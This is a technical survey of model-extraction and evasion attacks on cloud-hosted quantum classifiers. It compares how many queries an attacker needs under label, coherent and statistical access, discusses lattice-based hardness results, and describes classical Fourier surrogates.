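A fast method for copying any circuit of this size would break the pseudorandom function. Suppose a box contains either the function or a table of coin flips. Someone could run the copying method on the box, then compare the copy with the box on fresh inputs. The copy would match the function, but it would do no better than chance on coin flips, because the answers already seen reveal nothing about the rest. The comparison would therefore show what the box contains, which no efficient test is supposed to be able to do.

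The same reasoning applies to an attacker who receives only labels, since the label can be the function's output bit. For circuits that prepare a secret state, Zhao and colleagues encode the function's values in the signs of the state's amplitudes and use a SWAP test to compare the state with its copy.

The bound on how the time depends on G assumes that a quantum computer can't solve RingLWE in subexponential time, meaning any time that grows more slowly than every exponential. This is a stronger assumption than that RingLWE has no polynomial-time solution. Under it, the owner can use a small pseudorandom function on about G qubits, and learning the circuit takes time exponential in the smaller of G and n.

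Very small circuits are easy to learn. When G is of order log n, the gates touch at most 2G qubits, whose state space has at most 4^G dimensions. This is polynomial in n, so the attacker can find those qubits and run full tomography on them. Under the assumption, learning becomes computationally infeasible for gate counts only slightly above log n, whereas the number of queries doesn't become exponential in n until G does. Between those sizes, a modest number of answers contains enough information to identify the circuit, but extracting it may take too long.

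These results don't give a running time in years for a 50-qubit model, because the bound has the form e^(c·min(G,n)) and the constant c is unknown. At 50 qubits, the bound is about 5 × 10²¹ steps if c = 1 and about 148 steps if c = 0.1.

### Predicting outputs with a classical learner

A thief may want only a program that predicts the circuit's answers, rather than the circuit itself. *Efficient Learning for Linear Properties of Bounded-Gate Quantum Circuits* (Du, Hsieh and Tao, 2024) studies this goal for a classical learner. The circuit has G gates. The customer's inputs set the angles of t rotation gates, and the other G − t gates are Clifford gates in a layout the learner doesn't know. The learner sends inputs and collects measurement results, then has to predict the average value of an observable for new inputs without using the quantum computer again.

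Du and colleagues prove that, with mean squared error ε and T shots per input, the learner needs at least about t/(εT) inputs, and that about (t + nG)/ε are enough for an observable of unit size. (Their introduction gives the upper bound with ε² in place of ε.) For n = 50 qubits and G = 1,000 gates, t = 100 of them adjustable, with one shot per input and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the lower bound is about 10,000 inputs and the upper bound about 5 million. They describe the requirement as linear in t, which is true of the lower bound, but in the upper bound the term nG is 500 times larger than t in this example. They leave closing the gap between the bounds to future research.

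They also use a different assumption to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can make these predictions for every circuit of this kind. The assumption is, roughly, that some quantum computations have no fast classical imitation that works on most inputs, even with precomputed advice. A classical program might therefore fail to reproduce a circuit even if the circuit's owner published the design. This protects against a thief who wants to run the copy on ordinary hardware, while the RingLWE argument also protects against thieves with quantum computers.

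The classical learner can be efficient when the answers change slowly with the inputs, because a truncated Fourier series is then a good enough surrogate, and when the circuit has few non-Clifford gates. The second case is narrow for a quantum learner. The hard circuits of Zhao and colleagues contain about as many T gates (the gates usually added to Clifford gates to make them universal) as gates in total, so under the RingLWE assumption, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm learns every circuit with slightly more than log n T gates.

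### The lattice assumption after November 2026

The assumption behind the exponential bound has since come into doubt. LWE and RingLWE belong to lattice cryptography, named after regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards rely on related problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI model, that solves some lattice problems much faster than expected. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, these include some versions of RingLWE.

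The running time for a lattice built from k components of size n is n^(poly(k) · log n). For fixed k, this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial and grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. The premise of the learning theorem is therefore false for the affected versions of RingLWE.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, a blog post written before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded that RingLWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". A later update, reproduced in Tsai's (2026) *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the number of components. Aaronson thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

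The algorithm doesn't yet affect encryption in use today. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standards use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and that the speed-up appears only at much larger sizes. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest parameter sets of the two standards it examined. But this doesn't rescue the learning theorem, because its lower bound describes how time grows as circuits get larger, and an attack that is fast only asymptotically is enough to invalidate it.

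A second attack uses only classical computers. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving general logical formulas takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, builds on related results to derive a slightly subexponential attack on RingLWE when the secret consists of zeros and ones and the errors are small. This attack too matters only in theory. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

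A faster attack on RingLWE removes a reason for believing that no general method for copying circuits exists, but it doesn't provide such a method. Zhao and colleagues note that any other pseudorandom function could be used instead if it resists quantum attack and needs as few gates. One candidate is LWE without the ring structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the main systems based on them are secure.

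The substitution removes the ring structure, though, so evaluating the function means multiplying by a full table of coefficients, which takes about m² operations for a secret of m numbers. A circuit with G gates can therefore handle a secret of only about √G numbers, and a direct replacement would give a time exponential in √G instead of G. For 1,000 gates, √G is about 32. Pseudorandom functions not based on lattices might do better, since the block ciphers that encrypt ordinary files aim for the same property with relatively few operations.

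In a separate joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies gave no technical details, but said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and have no connection with Anthropic's lattice papers. What is public about these weaknesses therefore gives no further reason to doubt the lattice assumptions.

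### Hard circuits and trained circuits

Even with a secure replacement for RingLWE, the theorem would only show that no fast method copies every circuit with G gates. Zhao and colleagues note that their bounds don't settle whether most such circuits are hard to learn. The circuits they prove hard contain a function designed to look random to anyone without the key.

The owner of a trained classifier found angles that work by running a training algorithm on labelled examples for a feasible time. A thief who knows or guesses the circuit's layout can run the same algorithm, using the service's answers as labels. These labels may even be easier to learn from than the original data, because some circuit with this layout is certain to fit them, apart from shot noise. Nobody could train a circuit to compute a pseudorandom function this way, because a feasible training algorithm can find no pattern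 in the function's examples.

This doesn't prove that every trained model is easy to copy. The owner may have started with unusually good angles, taken from a related problem or found after thousands of failed attempts, and a thief starting elsewhere could get stuck. The owner may also have had richer training data than labels, such as the full output states of a physical experiment. In those cases copying could be harder than training was, but no theorem guarantees it, so the owner would have to test this by trying to copy its own model.

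An owner could add provable hardness by using a pseudorandom function to flip the answers on, say, 5% of inputs. If the function is secure, no feasible attack could predict which ones. But if the classifier was usually right, customers would get wrong answers on most of those inputs, and a thief who copied everything except the flips would have a more accurate model than the owner's.

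## How the attacker's access changes the count

An attacker with an ordinary account receives a label for each input, while one with coherent access can send entangled inputs, keep the quantum outputs and measure many of them jointly. Coherent access never makes copying the classifier harder. Compared with coherent access, an attacker with an ordinary account needs at most a moderate factor more queries if the copy only has to be accurate on average, but can need exponentially more if it has to be accurate on every input.

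### VC dimension and labelled examples

The comparison is simplest when the classifier always gives the same label for the same input. The secret is a function c that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of n bits, and the attacker knows only that c belongs to some class of functions. Learning theorists measure the richness of such a class by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The fat-shattering dimension, used earlier, extends this idea to probabilities.

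Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold" have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number either way, but no threshold gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. Parity rules on n-bit inputs have VC dimension n. Each rule has a secret subset of the n bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. When an input contains a single 1, the rule outputs 1 only if that bit is in the subset, so the n inputs of this kind can be labeled in every possible way. No larger set can be, because there are only 2ⁿ parity rules.

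Now suppose the attacker draws random inputs from an unknown distribution and sees their labels. With probability 1 − δ, the copy must mislabel at most a fraction ε of future inputs from the same distribution. If the class has VC dimension v, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

(v + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic version of the problem, the class may contain no function that fits the labels perfectly, and the copy only has to be at most ε worse than the best function in the class. The count rises to (v + log(1/δ))/ε². For parities on 50 bits with ε = δ = 0.01, natural logarithms and constants set to 1, the two formulas give about 5,500 and 550,000 examples.

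Quantum examples, which are superpositions of labelled inputs, are at least as useful as ordinary ones, because measuring one produces an ordinary example. Arunachalam and de Wolf proved that quantum examples reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor in both versions of the problem. They also showed that when labels are wrong with probability η, the lower bound for the first version grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at η = 0.4, for both ordinary and quantum examples.

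These results apply to methods that work for every input distribution. Quantum examples can help much more when the distribution is known. If all inputs are equally likely, a single quantum example of a parity rule reveals the whole secret subset with probability ½, while a classical learner needs about n examples. The quantum method quickly becomes unreliable as the distribution moves away from uniform, so an attacker who has to sample realistic customer data can't depend on it.

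### Queries in superposition

An attacker can usually choose the inputs to a service. In exact learning, the attacker must identify the secret function c completely. A classical query on x returns c(x). A quantum query accepts superpositions of inputs and maps each |x, b⟩ to |x, b ⊕ c(x)⟩, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2.

*A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2017) explains the two standard ways to exploit this. Grover's search finds a single secret string among N in about √N queries. The Bernstein-Vazirani algorithm learns a parity rule in one query. It prepares an equal superposition of all inputs and uses the query to flip the sign of every input whose label is 1. Hadamard gates then turn this pattern of signs into the secret subset, written as a string of n bits. A classical attacker needs n queries to learn the same rule, because each label carries at most one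 bit.

The savings from such methods are limited. Let Q be the number of quantum queries that a class requires, and N = 2ⁿ the number of possible inputs. Servedio and Gortler proved that a classical attacker who uses no randomness needs at most on the order of Q³ log N queries. Later work reduced this to Q³ log N / log Q for attackers who choose inputs at random. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* describes quantum and classical learning as "(up to polynomial factors) information-theoretically equivalent".

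For two decades, researchers conjectured that the true limit for randomised attackers was Q² + Q log N. If so, no class would give quantum queries a bigger advantage than Grover's search and the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm do. *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning* (Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande, 2026) refuted the conjecture and proved that both cubic bounds are the best possible, up to constants.

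The construction for attackers without randomness embeds a parity problem in a search problem. Each input consists of the index of one of q² blocks and two q-bit strings, x and y. The answer is 0 in every block except a hidden one, where it is xᵀAy modulo 2 for a secret q × q matrix of bits, A.

- A quantum attacker queries every block and every pair of strings in superposition. Hadamard gates on x then leave the vector Ay in its place for the hidden block, and zeros for the others. A generalisation of Grover's search picks out the non-zero part and finds the block in about q queries. The Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm then recovers A one column at a time, with q more.
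- A classical attacker without randomness may receive nothing but zeros. Each zero gives one linear equation for the q² entries of A, so a block could still be the hidden one after q² − 1 of them. Ruling out every block therefore takes q⁴ queries.

For q = 10, there are about 105 million possible inputs. The classical attacker needs at least 10,000 queries, and the quantum attacker needs a few tens, depending on the constants. A classical attacker who can choose queries at random closes most of this gap, because at least a quarter of the inputs in the hidden block give the answer 1. A few random queries per block are enough to find the hidden block, and q² more reveal the matrix. To defeat randomised attackers as well, Arunachalam and colleagues built a class in which the attacker needs about t hidden values, each at one of t² possible addresses. A classical search for all of them takes about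 t³ queries, while a quantum attacker needs about t.

A polynomial gap can still be large in practice. If 100 quantum queries identify a function of 50 bits, the general bound only guarantees that a randomised classical attacker can identify it with about 7.5 million queries, ignoring constants. Computing time can differ by even more. Servedio and Gortler described a class that a quantum computer can learn in polynomial time from ordinary labelled examples, but that a classical computer can't unless it can factor certain large numbers efficiently. For such a class, an attacker would gain more from owning a quantum computer than from having a quantum connection to the service.

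### Copies that are right on average

Most quantum classifiers give random answers, so their secrets aren't ordinary functions. Huang, Kueng and Preskill (2021), in *Information-theoretic bounds on quantum advantage in machine learning*, proved a limit that covers these too. The attacker wants to predict

f(x) = tr(O Φ(|x⟩⟨x|)),

where x is a string of bits, Φ is an unknown channel with m output qubits, and O is a known observable with values between −1 and 1. A cloud classifier has this form if Φ includes both the encoding of the data and the secret circuit, and O is the final reading.

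Suppose an attacker with coherent access can reach a mean squared error of ε with N_Q uses of the channel. Then a classical learner can reach a mean squared error of order ε with at most on the order of

m N_Q / ε

uses. The classical learner in this theorem has very modest access. It draws inputs from the relevant distribution, runs the process once on each, and records the result of measuring O. A customer who receives one-shot labels can do exactly this.

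The proof uses a packing, here a list of M candidate channels whose predictions differ from each other by more than 4ε in mean square. As in the earlier proofs, a successful quantum learner must obtain about log M bits. Each use of the channel returns m qubits, which adds at most order m bits, so N_Q is at least of order (log M)/m.

Huang and colleagues make the list as long as possible for the classical learner, so every channel in the class is within 4ε of some candidate, since otherwise it could be added to the list. The learner picks the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on the recorded results, much as in the label attack on circuits with G gates. About (log M)/ε results are enough. Dividing the classical count by the quantum one cancels log M and leaves m/ε.

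A root-mean-square error of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.01. If the service outputs a single qubit, the factor m/ε is 100, so if an attack needs a million coherent uses, a customer who receives only labels would need at most about 100 million, ignoring constants. If the coherent attacker receives all the output qubits of a twenty-qubit circuit, the factor is 2,000. Huang and colleagues also give an example in which the classical learner needs on the order of m N_Q/ε uses, so nobody can improve the general formula.

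Refusing to release quantum states therefore can't make an average-case attack take exponentially many queries if it would otherwise take few. But the theorem is only about queries. Huang and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply classical and quantum computers are equally fast, and a customer who receives only labels may still need a quantum computer to find the candidate that fits best.

### Copies that are right on every input

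The limit disappears when the copy has to be accurate on every input. Huang and colleagues show this with an unknown n-qubit state ρ and the 4ⁿ n-qubit products of Pauli matrices. The input x specifies one product, Pₓ, and the attacker has to predict its average value, tr(Pₓρ). This is a "flipped" model of the kind described earlier.

The difficulty is that many Pauli products are incompatible. On one qubit, XZ = −ZX, so no measurement of a single copy can reveal the values of both X and Z. With two copies, the minus signs cancel:

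(X ⊗ X)(Z ⊗ Z) = XZ ⊗ XZ = (−ZX) ⊗ (−ZX) = (Z ⊗ Z)(X ⊗ X).

The same cancellation works for any two Pauli products, so one joint measurement on two copies can read all 4ⁿ values of Pₓ ⊗ Pₓ. The attacker measures each qubit of the first copy together with the matching qubit of the second in the Bell basis, a standard set of four entangled states.

The hardest states show how much this helps. Let ρ = (I + P)/2ⁿ for a secret product P. Every product except P and the identity has an average of exactly 0, so an attacker who measures one product at a time learns almost nothing until they happen to choose P. In the joint measurement, P ⊗ P always gives +1, while each wrong product gives +1 half the time. Each pair of copies therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. At twenty qubits, 47 pairs identify P among 1.1 trillion products with probability above 99%.

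For a general state, the joint measurements give the square of each average but not its sign. If the square is close to zero, the attacker predicts zero. Otherwise, the attacker finds the sign with a joint measurement that takes a majority vote over several copies. The result of the vote is almost certain, so the measurement barely disturbs the copies and the attacker can reuse them for many other products. Predicting M products to within ε takes on the order of log(M/δ)/ε⁴ copies. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, predicting all the products on twenty qubits takes about 320,000 copies.

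The table gives the number of copies needed to predict every Pauli average to within a constant error, leaving out constant factors.

| Attacker's access | Bound | 4 qubits | 10 qubits | 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint measurements on stored copies | n, necessary and sufficient | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Any measurement, one copy at a time | n2ⁿ, sufficient | 64 | 10,240 | 21 million |
| One named product per copy | 4ⁿ, necessary and sufficient | 256 | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10¹² |

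Huang and colleagues proved that the count in the middle row must also grow exponentially, even if the attacker chooses each measurement based on earlier results. The middle and top rows differ in whether the attacker has quantum memory, the ability to keep one copy intact until others arrive. The Bell measurements require room for only two copies at a time, or 40 qubits in the twenty-qubit case, but finding the signs requires more.

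A customer of an ordinary service has the access described in the bottom row, because the provider performs the measurement and returns only its result. By keeping the state to itself, the provider can force an attacker who needs every prediction to be accurate to make exponentially many queries. But this gives little protection against an attacker who only needs accuracy on average. For any state, the squares of the 4ⁿ averages add up to at most 2ⁿ, so at twenty qubits a copy that always predicts zero has a mean squared error below one in a million.

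The gap also depends on the state. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, it was exponential for the mixed states above but marginal for products of single-qubit states. A suitable measurement of a single copy of such a product state can yield up to n useful bits.

### Answers given only as averages

Some attackers see only averages. A statistical query to a quantum process specifies an input state ρ, an observable O with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The reply is a number α that satisfies

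|α − tr(O Φ(ρ))| ≤ τ.

*Learning Quantum Processes with Quantum Statistical Queries* (Wadhwa and Doosti, 2025) introduced this form of access and used it to attack a type of hardware token. The attacker chooses both the input and the observable, which is more freedom than a classifier's customer has. But the error in each answer can take any value within the tolerance, even one chosen to mislead.

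Nietner (2023), in *Unifying (Quantum) Statistical and Parametrized (Quantum) Algorithms*, gives a general lower bound for queries of this kind. It compares the candidate models with a fixed reference model, such as a device that outputs pure noise. Let s be the largest share of the candidates whose answer to any one query differs from the reference answer by more than τ. An attacker who has to tell the candidates from the reference with probability α needs at least

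(2α − 1)/s

queries. For all the other candidates, the service can give the reference answer without exceeding the tolerance, so the attacker learns nothing. Finding the lower bound for a particular secret then comes down to calculating s.

In one example, the device ignores its input and outputs the state (I + 3εP)/2ⁿ, where P is one of M possible Pauli products. The reference device outputs pure noise, I/2ⁿ. When the attacker's observable O is expanded in Pauli products, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1. The two devices' answers differ by 3ε times the coefficient of P, so they can differ by more than τ for at most 9ε²/τ² of the M products. The attacker therefore needs on the order of Mτ²/ε² queries. Wadhwa and Doosti prove that this holds even if the copy's predictions only have to be accurate on average over input states. If τ = ε, the count grows in proportion to M,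 whereas with shadow tomography on stored copies it grows only as the square of log M.

Wadhwa and Doosti also consider attackers who want to copy a whole random circuit to within a small diamond distance. Their first case is a set of circuits called a unitary 2-design, whose averages and variances match those of completely random unitaries. For any fixed input and observable, the variance of the answer across the set is at most 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so nearly every circuit gives almost the same answer. If the attacker succeeds with probability α on a fraction β of the circuits, the number of queries q satisfies

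q + 1 ≥ (2α − 1) β τ² (2ⁿ + 1).

An average of 1,024 outcomes of ±1 has a standard error of at most 1/32. With τ = 1/32 and α = β = 0.9, the bound is 737 queries at twenty qubits and about 790 billion at fifty. The bound is therefore weak for small machines, even though it grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Random Clifford circuits form a 2-design, and learning one from averages alone is exponentially hard, even though an attacker who can use the circuit directly can learn it efficiently.

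For completely random unitaries, the bound becomes

q + 1 ≥ (α − ½) β exp(2ⁿτ²/48).

With the same values, this is about 660 million queries at twenty qubits and a number with nearly 9,500 digits at thirty. Full tomography with coherent access would take only about 10¹⁹ uses at thirty qubits, for an error of 0.1. If the attacker receives only averages with a fixed tolerance, no realistic number of them is enough to copy such a circuit.

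Nietner also studies queries that return the average result of a joint measurement on k copies of an unknown state. For the output states of Clifford circuits, the attacker still needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries when k is 1 or 2, as long as the tolerance shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. When k is of order n, about n queries are enough, so joint measurements on enough copies can make up for having only averages. For shallow circuits with gates in a brickwork pattern and depth of order log n, about n³ single-copy queries are enough.

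These lower bounds may not hold for a classifier, because they apply to attackers who want to copy an entire state or process, whereas a label customer only needs the effect E. The circuits are also hard to tell apart because a typical member of a 2-design, read out on one qubit, outputs "yes" on a given input with probability very close to ½. A useful classifier gives more confident answers, from which an attacker can learn much more.

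### When repeated queries remove the tolerance

Repeated queries average away ordinary shot noise, so it isn't a fixed tolerance. Wadhwa and Doosti treat this case separately. If each reply is correct on average, their algorithm for predicting the outputs of a process no longer needs a small tolerance, and the number of queries it needs falls in proportion to τ². The attacker doesn't have to repeat the same input, because fitting many different inputs also averages out the noise. A provider that stores each answer and returns it when the same input recurs would stop averaging by repetition, but not by fitting different inputs.

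Some exponential bounds still hold when the attacker averages over many shots. Reaching a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² shots per query. In the 2-design bound, the number of queries is proportional to τ²2ⁿ, so the total number of shots is of order 2ⁿ whatever tolerance the attacker chooses. To do better, an attacker has to use the individual outcomes or joint measurements.

Rounding comes closer to a true tolerance. If a service calculates a probability very precisely and then rounds it to two decimals, repeating the query gives the same answer. But if the shot noise is larger than the rounding step, the rounded answers vary, and their average can be more precise than any single answer. For example, with 1,024 shots and a probability near ½, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the rounding step is one point.

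A provider could also choose its errors deliberately. For example, it could give the reference answer whenever that is within τ of the truth, as the hypothetical service in the proof of the general lower bound does. Customers would then get answers that were wrong by up to τ. A small τ would hide very little about a trained classifier with confident answers.

### The shot cost of finding gradients

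Finite shots can hinder an attacker who wants to fool a classifier much more than one who wants to copy it. *When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, July 2026) studies evasion, in which an attacker makes a small change to an input so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker has white-box access, so there is nothing left to extract, but it must still find the gradient, which shows how the classifier's loss changes with each input feature.

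On a classical network, calculating the full gradient takes about five times as long as one prediction, however many features there are. On a quantum computer, the standard method is the parameter-shift rule. If feature xᵢ sets the angle of a rotation gate, the derivative of the average output is

½ [ f(xᵢ + π/2) − f(xᵢ − π/2) ],

with all other features held fixed. The attacker has to run two shifted circuits for every feature, with enough shots on each to tell the two averages apart.

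Let F be the number of features and s the number of shots per feature. Each component of the estimated gradient has its own random error, so the estimate points in a slightly wrong direction. This makes a step of a given length less effective, by an amount that grows like F/s. To keep that loss constant, s has to grow in proportion to F, so the total number of shots across all F features is of order F². If the attacker also increases the step length like √F, which keeps the typical change per feature constant, the total grows like F^(5/2).

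Li and colleagues tested this in simulations with 16 to 784 features and 4 to 10 qubits, using two standard sets of small images. The total grew as F^3.00 on one set and F^3.07 on the other. It grew faster than F^(5/2) mainly because the gradients of their deep circuits shrank as F increased, which made them harder to measure. At 784 features, one altered image took about 500 million shots, or 15 hours at 100 microseconds per shot.

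They also ran a classifier with 12 features on four qubits of an IBM processor and attacked 100 inputs. With two shots per feature, the attack left the classifier with 42% accuracy, compared with 46% in simulation. With 2,048 shots, accuracy fell to 14%, close to the 12% in simulation and the 10% that an exact gradient would give. Most of the classifier's resistance therefore came from shot noise, and device errors added little.

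The need for many measurements protects a classifier only if its circuit is too hard to simulate. An attacker who knows the parameters of a ten-qubit circuit can simulate it on an ordinary computer and easily calculate the gradient. Every circuit in the study was small enough for this, so the experiments establish how the number of measurements grows but don't demonstrate a working defence. The derivation also assumes unbiased gradient estimates from one run of the circuit at a time. Li and colleagues leave open whether biased methods could do better on complex circuits.

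None of these figures is a lower bound on copying, because a thief never needs the gradient of the served model with respect to its inputs. The thief trains a copy by adjusting the copy's own parameters to match recorded answers. If the copy is a quantum circuit, training it may require many parameter-shift measurements, but the thief runs those on another machine. They take time and money but add no queries to the provider's log.

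Copying might even let an attacker get around the shot requirement. An attacker with a good classical copy could calculate its gradients with little computation, use them to alter an input, and send that input to the original. Li and colleagues exclude such transfer attacks from their bound. They cite evidence that inputs designed to fool a classical model fool quantum classifiers only some of the time, because the two kinds of model learn different features.

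## Copying a classifier of ordinary data with a classical model

A service that accepts only classical data prevents both attackers and honest customers from sending arbitrary quantum states. A copy therefore only has to be right on the states that the encoding can produce. If the encoding is public and those states have few independent components, a classical computer can copy the classifier from a modest number of answers, however large the secret circuit is.

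### Answers that fix all the others

The answer f(x) = tr(E ρ(x)) is linear in ρ(x). Suppose the encoded states span a space of dimension m. The thief can then choose m inputs x₁, …, xₘ whose states are linearly independent, and write every other encoded state as a weighted sum of them:

ρ(x) = w₁(x) ρ(x₁) + … + wₘ(x) ρ(xₘ).

Multiplying both sides by E and taking the trace gives

f(x) = w₁(x) f(x₁) + … + wₘ(x) f(xₘ).

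The weights depend only on the encoding, so the thief can calculate them without any queries. Exact probabilities at m suitable inputs therefore determine the answer to every input, and the thief does not need to find E or the gates that produced it.

A single qubit with the encoding ½(I + cos x X + sin x Y) has m = 3. If the thief queries the angles 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, the weight of the answer at xⱼ is

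wⱼ(x) = (1 + 2 cos(x − xⱼ))/3.

This is 1 at xⱼ and 0 at the other two angles, so the copy agrees with the service at all three angles and, by linearity, everywhere else.

For four qubits, m can't exceed 256, the number of real parameters in a 16 × 16 effect. The four-qubit classifier described at the start has m = 81. The thief queries all 81 combinations of the three angles above and weights each answer by the product of its four single-qubit weights. If the owner loaded a single feature into all four qubits, m would be only 9.

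### Shot noise and badly placed inputs

The service estimates each answer from a finite number of shots, so the copy's answers are noisy too. The variance of the copy's answer at x is the sum of the variances of the m measured answers, each multiplied by the square of that answer's weight. For the equally spaced angles above, the squared weights add up to 1 at every x. With 1,024 shots per request, 81 requests therefore give a copy whose standard error at any one input is at most 1/64, the same limit as for a single answer from the service.

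Other choices of inputs can be much worse. Suppose the thief queries a one-qubit service only at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 radians. The three states are still linearly independent, so exact answers would be enough. But to predict the answer at π, the thief has to multiply the middle answer by −399 and each of the others by 200. This magnifies the noise about 490 times, so the thief needs about 240,000 times as many shots to compensate. With four features restricted in the same way, predicting the answer at the opposite corner of the data space magnifies the noise 57 billion times.

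A linear system that magnifies small errors like this is called ill-conditioned. *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models* (Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer, 2022) shows that this happens whenever two data points lie too close together. A provider could cause this problem for attackers by rejecting inputs outside a narrow range, but this would help less than one would expect from the magnified errors. Honest customers would be confined to the same range, and between −0.1 and 0.1 an attacker could predict the rest from the three answers with hardly any magnification of errors.

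### Counting frequencies

Many designs load the data several times, with trained gates between the loads. The state then depends on secret angles, so the thief can't calculate ρ(x). But the output is still a weighted sum of known functions, and the encoding gates alone determine those functions.

A rotation about the z axis by angle x multiplies one part of the state by e^(−ix/2) and the other by e^(ix/2). After L rotations by the same x, each amplitude is a sum of terms e^(ikx), with k between −L/2 and L/2 in whole steps. A probability multiplies amplitudes by complex conjugates, which subtracts one exponent from another. The possible frequencies in the output are therefore the whole numbers from −L to L, which makes 2L + 1. With D features, the output is a Fourier series

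f(x) = Σ c_ω e^(iω·x),

where ω lists one frequency for each feature. The series has at most

T = (2L + 1)^D

terms. Four features loaded once give 3⁴ = 81, as before. Ten features loaded three times each give 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

The trained gates affect only the coefficients c_ω. Neither the number of qubits nor the number of gates appears in T, so a 50-qubit circuit that loads each of four features once has only 81 unknowns.

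### The surrogate procedure and its cost

Schreiber and colleagues turned the Fourier form into a method for building a classical surrogate of a trained quantum model. They meant it as a tool for owners, but the procedure uses only the model's outputs, so a thief who knows the encoding can follow it too:

1. For each feature, choose 2L + 1 equally spaced angles between 0 and 2π. Combining them gives a grid of T inputs.
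2. Run the model N times on each input and average the results.
3. Find the T coefficients that best fit these averages by least squares.

To guarantee a worst-case error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, Schreiber and colleagues need a total of

(2T‖M‖²/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + T ln 2)

runs, where ‖M‖ is the largest absolute value that the measurement can return, which is 1 for a yes-or-no classifier. For large T, the count grows like T²/ε².

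The T² appears because the proof allows for the errors in all T coefficients adding up at a single input. A more direct argument shows that far fewer runs are enough. At any one input, the surrogate is about as accurate as an average of N shots, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its error exceeds 0.9ε is at most 2 exp(−1.62ε²N). The error is also a Fourier series with the same frequencies, which limits how fast it can change from one input to the next. If it stays below 0.9ε on a fine mesh of K = (10πDL)^D points, it stays below ε everywhere. The thief doesn't have to query the mesh, which serves only to prove that

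N = ln(2K/δ)/(1.62ε²)

shots per grid input are enough. The total then grows only slightly faster than T.

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. In the last column, the standard error at each input is at most 0.1, but there is no guarantee for all inputs at once.

| Features, loads of each | Grid inputs T | Shots, Schreiber and colleagues | Shots, direct argument | Shots, standard error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
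| 4, 1 | 81 | 984,000 | 123,000 | 2,025 |
| 6, 3 | 117,649 | 1.9 × 10¹² | 315 million | 2.9 million |
| 10, 3 | 282 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 7.1 billion |

Copying the four-feature classifier with a worst-case error of 0.1 takes 162 requests of 1,024 shots each, two for each grid input. Reconstructing an unrestricted four-qubit effect to the same accuracy took about 15,700 requests. With ten features loaded three times each, the grid has 282 million inputs, so copying the classifier takes at least that many requests.

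The least-squares step doesn't work if the service returns only the more probable label, but that label still depends on a weighted sum of T known functions. It is "yes" when the sum, f(x) − ½, is positive. Rules of this kind have a VC dimension of at most T. For T = 81 and ε = δ = 0.01, the earlier formula gives about 8,600 random labelled examples, with constants set to 1. If the service averages enough shots to make its labels reliable, linear programming can quickly find weights that fit them.

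### Smaller surrogates for realistic data

The full grid covers every possible record, including combinations of features that no customer would send. Two papers from 2025 propose saving queries by ignoring most of the grid.

*Local surrogates for quantum machine learning* (Nair and Ferrie, 2025) describes a way to copy a model on one region of the data at a time. The method first trains a small quantum circuit to imitate the model in that region, then converts the circuit into a Fourier series. One simulation copied a quantum classifier that distinguishes two species of iris using two features per flower. For the 30 flowers in a central region, a one-qubit circuit reproduced the classifier's output with an R² of 0.94, accounting for 94% of the variation. The Fourier series then matched the small circuit almost perfectly.

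Their second test used medical records of breast tumours, reduced to six features that the circuit loaded three times each. The full method needs 117,649 functions. Nair and Ferrie kept only the 37 that are constant or depend on a single feature, and the R² stayed above 0.7, meaning that up to 30% of the variation was unexplained. The series also approximated the small local circuit, whose own accuracy fell as the region grew. A thief who wants to serve one narrow group of customers might accept such a copy, but it would be a poor replacement for the whole service.

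Hernicht, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2025) were more concerned about memory. In *Enhancing the Scalability of Classical Surrogates for Real-World Quantum Machine Learning Applications*, they estimate that a laptop with 16 GB can build the full surrogate of a two-layer model with only four qubits, and that 13 qubits would need a supercomputer. These limits come from storing the whole matrix of the linear system. On an equally spaced grid, a fast Fourier transform can find the coefficients without that matrix, using memory proportional to T. For 282 million coefficients, that is about 4.5 GB per copy of the data, so the number of inputs to query is a more serious obstacle than memory.

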